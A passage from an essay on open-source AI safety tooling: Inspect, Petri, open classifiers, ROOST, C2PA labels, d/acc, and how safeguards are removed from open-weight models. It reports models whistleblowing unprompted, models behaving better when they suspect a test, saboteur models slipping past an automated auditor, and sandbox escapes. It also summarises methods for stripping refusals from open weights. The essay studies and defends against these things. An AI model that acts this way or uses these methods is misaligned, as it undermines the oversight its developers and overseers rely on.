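Web encryption also works for a shop whether or not other shops use it. The shop needs browsers that support the same protocol, but it doesn't need cooperation from rivals or criminals. AI safety often depends on what rivals do. A company that refuses to release a dangerous model does little to protect the public if a rival releases a similar one the next month. Outsiders can inspect open AI testing software, as they can OpenSSL, but they can't use it to make the rival run the tests or act on the results.

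### Heartbleed and xz Utils

Being able to inspect a program doesn't mean anyone has done so carefully. In April 2014 researchers at Google and a Finnish security company announced a bug in OpenSSL called Heartbleed. The program didn't check the length of a certain kind of message, so an attacker could make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might include passwords or the website's secret key. The bug had been in the public code for two years and affected about half a million websites that browsers trusted. Thieves used it to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

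OpenSSL had one full-time worker and a small group of part-time contributors. Its foundation took in less than $1 million a year, about $2,000 of it from donations and the rest from contract work. Large companies and governments depended on the program, but each could use it without paying and hope that someone else was maintaining it.

The second failure was deliberate. The xz Utils programs compress files and come with most versions of the Linux operating system. Their main developer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and should share control. Jia Tan gained shared control and in early 2024 added a back door that could have let its owner take over many Linux servers.

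Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door in March 2024 after noticing that his logins were taking about half a second too long. It had reached only a few early or test versions of Linux. Freund could investigate because the software was open, which is an advantage over a secret product. But he was not auditing xz, and without the delay he might not have looked. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, but many experts suspect a government because the operation was carried out so patiently.

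Companies paid for much of the repair work after Heartbleed. About a dozen, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to support important open-source projects. Part of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The European Parliament set aside €1 million for a pilot project to audit open-source software that EU institutions used, and the EU later paid rewards to people who found bugs.

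Germany went further in 2022 by creating the Sovereign Tech Fund, which has spent more than €20 million on dozens of open projects. After the xz attack, it also started a fellowship that pays individual maintainers. A government can do this without inspecting anyone or making new rules, and it needs only enough technical staff to choose projects well. Collin cleaned up xz himself and released a safe version two months after Freund's discovery.

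## Open-source safety tools for AI

Germany's fund pays people to maintain open software that others wrote. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes software for testing AI models and gives it away. AI companies have also released some of their own safety tools, including one that checks a model for deception and one that screens messages for harmful content. A regulator with few engineers can use all of these tools for free, but it can't assume that the companies it worries about use them too.

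### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its framework for testing AI models, in May 2024. Inspect provides the parts that every test needs, so a researcher only has to write what is new. According to AISI's *Tutorial*, each test, or "task", has a dataset of problems, a solver that produces an answer to each problem, and a scorer that grades the answers.

One example in the Inspect tutorial tests a model's ability to hack. The dataset contains puzzles, each with a short piece of text called a flag hidden in a computer system. The solver gives the model an isolated Linux machine, where it can type commands, read the results and try something else. The example allows 30 messages and three attempts. The scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag. To run the same test on a competitor's model, the tester changes one name in the command. Inspect also logs every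 step, so someone else can check whether the model solved the puzzle or found a way to cheat.

Some answers are too complicated for a simple check, so Inspect can use a model to grade them. In the tutorial's example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester chooses a different grader. An inspector who didn't know about that setting could get flattering results without realising why.

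A hacking test also has to keep the model from attacking real computers. Inspect runs outside an isolated machine and sends the model's commands into it. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, offers stronger isolation for more dangerous tests and warns that a future model might try to attack Inspect. After the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, isolation may be the part of the software that a new testing body most needs to copy.

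More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026). Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on top of it. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, also used Inspect's built-in agent in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

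### Petri

Inspect runs tests that someone has already designed. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates much of the design work. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an "auditor" model simulates it for the target model. The auditor plays the user, invents documents and fakes the results of any tools the target model tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model then scores each transcript from 0 to 1 for behaviour such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

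In its first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 such scenarios on 14 frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 (lower is better), slightly ahead of GPT-5. The worst models scored about 0.44. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use because they depend on which scenarios the researchers choose.

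In one group of scenarios, the models worked inside fictional companies whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. They did this more often when their instructions gave them a lot of freedom and when the company's leaders were involved. Some even tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. A test with a fixed list of questions would probably have missed this behavior.

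Anthropic wrote the scenarios and the scoring, and its own model came first, which is an obvious reason to be suspicious of the result. But it also published the tool, so a competitor or a government can change the scenarios, use a different judge and rerun the comparison. The whistleblowing results were less flattering to the company, since Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models compared.

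Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced dependence on one company's models by using auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of the two auditors ran 181 scenarios on every model tested, which gave 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well.

The update was also meant to address models that notice they are being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47%. They also made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. These models get good scores for the wrong reason, so someone has to read the transcripts.

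Another experiment shows more clearly how much human reading matters. Anthropic tested its audit process on three models that researchers had set up as saboteurs. The automated auditor caught one on its own. A human auditor found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concern. An agency that ran the tool and read only the summary would have cleared two of the three models.

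### Open classifiers and ROOST

A classifier screens messages while people are using a product. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a classifier that comes in two sizes, and anyone may download and modify either. Most classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples and have to be retrained when the rules change. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this model instead reads a written policy along with the message, then gives a verdict and its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating and start using it the same day.

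OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on a test that gave it several policies at once, compared with 52.2% for an internal OpenAI model. These scores don't directly show accuracy on each policy, because an answer counted as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47% (0.86^5).

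On two public sets of messages, the larger version had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI acknowledges that its own safety model is too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform publishes, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Internally, it uses small, fast models to pick out the messages worth a closer look. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces a similar open model, which has only 1.7 billion parameters and is fast enough for live chat.

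Performance also varies a lot with the type of harm. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports that in tests, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 71% to 99% of harmful material, depending on the category, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 42% to 87%.

A classifier must avoid flagging harmless messages as well as catch harmful ones, since one that flagged everything would catch 100% of the harmful messages. If a platform carries a million messages a day and 1,000 are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Someone has to review the alarms, or the platform has to accept that it will block many innocent people.

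A non-profit called ROOST builds free safety software for online platforms. It launched in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. One of its tools, Osprey, applies a platform's rules automatically. Discord built and donated it, and Bluesky and Matrix use it too. Another, Coop, helps staff review suspicious material and report child abuse images. ROOST bought Coop's technology from a start-up and spent several months rebuilding it so that others could run it themselves, according to its *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026).

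ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes a small messaging company that pays $260 a month to run Coop, about 60% less than the alternatives. In two weeks the company found 19 threats to children that it would otherwise have missed. ROOST chose this example to promote its own product, and the account doesn't give the number of false alarms. Still, a company that size could hardly have built such a system itself, and a regulator can more reasonably require one when a free version exists.

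Some free tools should not be fully open. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for new child abuse images that works with Coop, but organisations must apply for it and show that they can review and report what they find (ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026)). An abuser with a private copy could keep altering an image until the classifier missed it.

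### Signed labels for pictures and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes an open standard for recording where a file came from. Under the standard, a camera or AI image generator attaches a record of how it made the picture. The record includes a hash, a short number calculated from the picture that changes if the picture is altered. The device or program signs the record with a secret key, and a certificate identifies the signer, much as one does for a website. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature.

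A valid label is good evidence of who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because someone can photograph a screen. A missing label proves almost nothing, because older cameras don't add labels, screenshots don't keep them, and many platforms remove them when they compress a file.

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with one of these labels to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any information about the video's origin, and it put this in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts. Some of these companies had publicly supported the standard, and some failed to label content from their own AI tools.

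The label fails when it depends on someone who gains little from it. A news agency wants people to know that its photographs are real, but a platform gets the same advertising revenue either way. California has tried to change this with AB 853, a law signed in October 2025 that makes platforms use technology the state did not have to design. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must show users the information in such labels and may not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible.

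### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the best-known argument for relying on tools like these. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called his position "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He argues that some technologies mainly help attackers while others mainly help defenders. In his view, speeding up the defensive ones, such as vaccines, air filtering, secure software and ways of checking information, makes everyone safer without any authority having to decide who can be trusted.

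The alternative is a central body strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Buterin objects that such a body would itself be dangerous, because someone could capture it or it could make a mistake that nobody else could correct. He adds that societies that are easy to defend have tended to be freer, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

The American testing centre's missing reports, the order against Claude Fable 5 and the House committee's findings about the FAA's managers give this worry some support. None of these bodies had nearly as much power as a world AI authority would need.

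However, many of the people an AI system could harm never chose or rejected a safety tool. If someone starts an epidemic with a chatbot's help, other developers' careful testing of their own chatbots does nothing for the people who die. Buterin can reply that clean air and vaccines protect people no matter who released the virus, but they do so only once they are in place. Getting them to everyone is a huge job, even with a programme like Operation Warp Speed, and the virus spreads in the meantime.

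A careless developer can also choose not to use these tools. Unlike web encryption, Petri may give a developer a reason to delay a product, so the developers most willing to run it will often be the ones who need it least. Publishing a better test doesn't change that, although customers, insurers or a regulator could insist that developers run one.

Buterin seems to accept part of this. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he supports legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to shut down only one company. This is close to Plan A's off-switch, with better protection against favouritism. Buterin, the leading advocate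 of decentralised defence, would therefore keep a powerful central control in reserve.

### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for voluntary safeguards. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen every request with a classifier, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without that classifier.

Users of an open model can also remove its trained refusals. Safety training mostly teaches a model not to give dangerous answers, but leaves the knowledge in place. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that a little further training on a few harmful examples undid much of this safety training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on one pattern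 in each model's internal activity. Someone who has the weights can erase that pattern without retraining the model.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated tampering and reported that the protection survived hundreds of steps of further training. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them.

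A more promising method is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of them at AISI, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the removed knowledge through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of similar text. This resistance was more than ten times as durable as that of the earlier methods the researchers compared.

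Filtering is a real improvement, but the attack still takes little compute. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in about nine hours. An attacker would also have to find the right text, which may be the harder part. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

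How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. CAISI estimated in its DeepSeek evaluation that American frontier models lead Chinese ones by roughly eight months. If Chinese developers keep publishing their best weights, an ability that American companies guard today could be available to anyone, without safeguards, in less than a year. A rule that binds only American companies would mostly delay the spread of such abilities. This is a good argument for Buterin's defensive technologies, since governments could use the delay to repair software and stockpile medicines. It is also an argument for an international agreement, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

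### Who pays for the tools

Many of these tools come from a government or from the companies a regulator would want to examine. The British government funds Inspect, Anthropic built Petri, and OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard and helped fund ROOST. An open tool can therefore be publicly funded, and it isn't necessarily independent of industry.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed its testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by JJ Allaire, who created Inspect. Anthropic said the move would help people see the results as neutral. It should help, but Meridian Labs will need funding, and AI developers are among the few organisations that care most about AI testing. AISI, a British public body, has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research, so it now relies on a tool that began at one of the companies it tests.

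Maintaining a tool gets less attention than launching it. Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, nearly ran short of engineering time in late 2025. Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that ran it, had a three-month, £53,000 contract with AISI. It had asked for enough funding to employ the equivalent of three full-time people but got enough for 1.2, partly because the contract now had to include 20% value-added tax. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and contributions promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45.

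The users it interviewed and surveyed, including staff at AISI and CAISI, complained that some tests crashed and others went wrong without anyone noticing. They had to check the tests themselves before trusting them, so different teams repeated the same work. Donors on a funding website covered a $50,000 appeal, and some said a larger funder should take over. The AISI contract cost £53,000 a quarter, which over a year came to about 0.3% of the institute's budget. OpenSSL was similarly short of money before Heartbleed.

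Another London non-profit, Generality Labs, has since taken over the collection. In November 2026 it was accepting code only from contributors it had approved in advance. Anyone may still read, copy and run the tests. Fewer people can now repair them, but the maintainers have less unfamiliar code to check.

### What a regulator can borrow

Shared tools help regulators most with work that others already know how to do. Before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced one of the developer's published results to check that it was running the model correctly. An agency with two or three engineers could do something similar with Inspect Evals and quickly learn whether a company's published scores were roughly right. AISI's playbook also explains how to run a model's code safely, control costs and keep records of every request. AISI invites other organisations to use the design for "building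 their own AISI", which could save a small country a year or two of mistakes.

Common formats for recording test results also help. Two agencies can get different scores for the same model because they gave it different instructions or different amounts of time to work, and they may not have recorded these settings. In 2026, Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away money, granted $63,000 to a group whose standard for recording test results CAISI has adopted. The grant is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model, and the standard makes it easier for several governments to share the testing.

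Developers can train their models on Petri's published scenarios, but a regulator can use an open framework such as Inspect and keep its own questions secret, just as a bank uses a public cipher with a secret key. The regulator would need specialists to write those questions, who are harder to find than software.

The tools are least useful for deciding what a result means. If a model solves 40% of the hacking puzzles, or a judge gives it 0.3 for deception, an official still has to decide whether it is safe to release. The official also needs access to the model, and a developer that refused to share it early could prevent officials from using any of these tools until the product was on sale.
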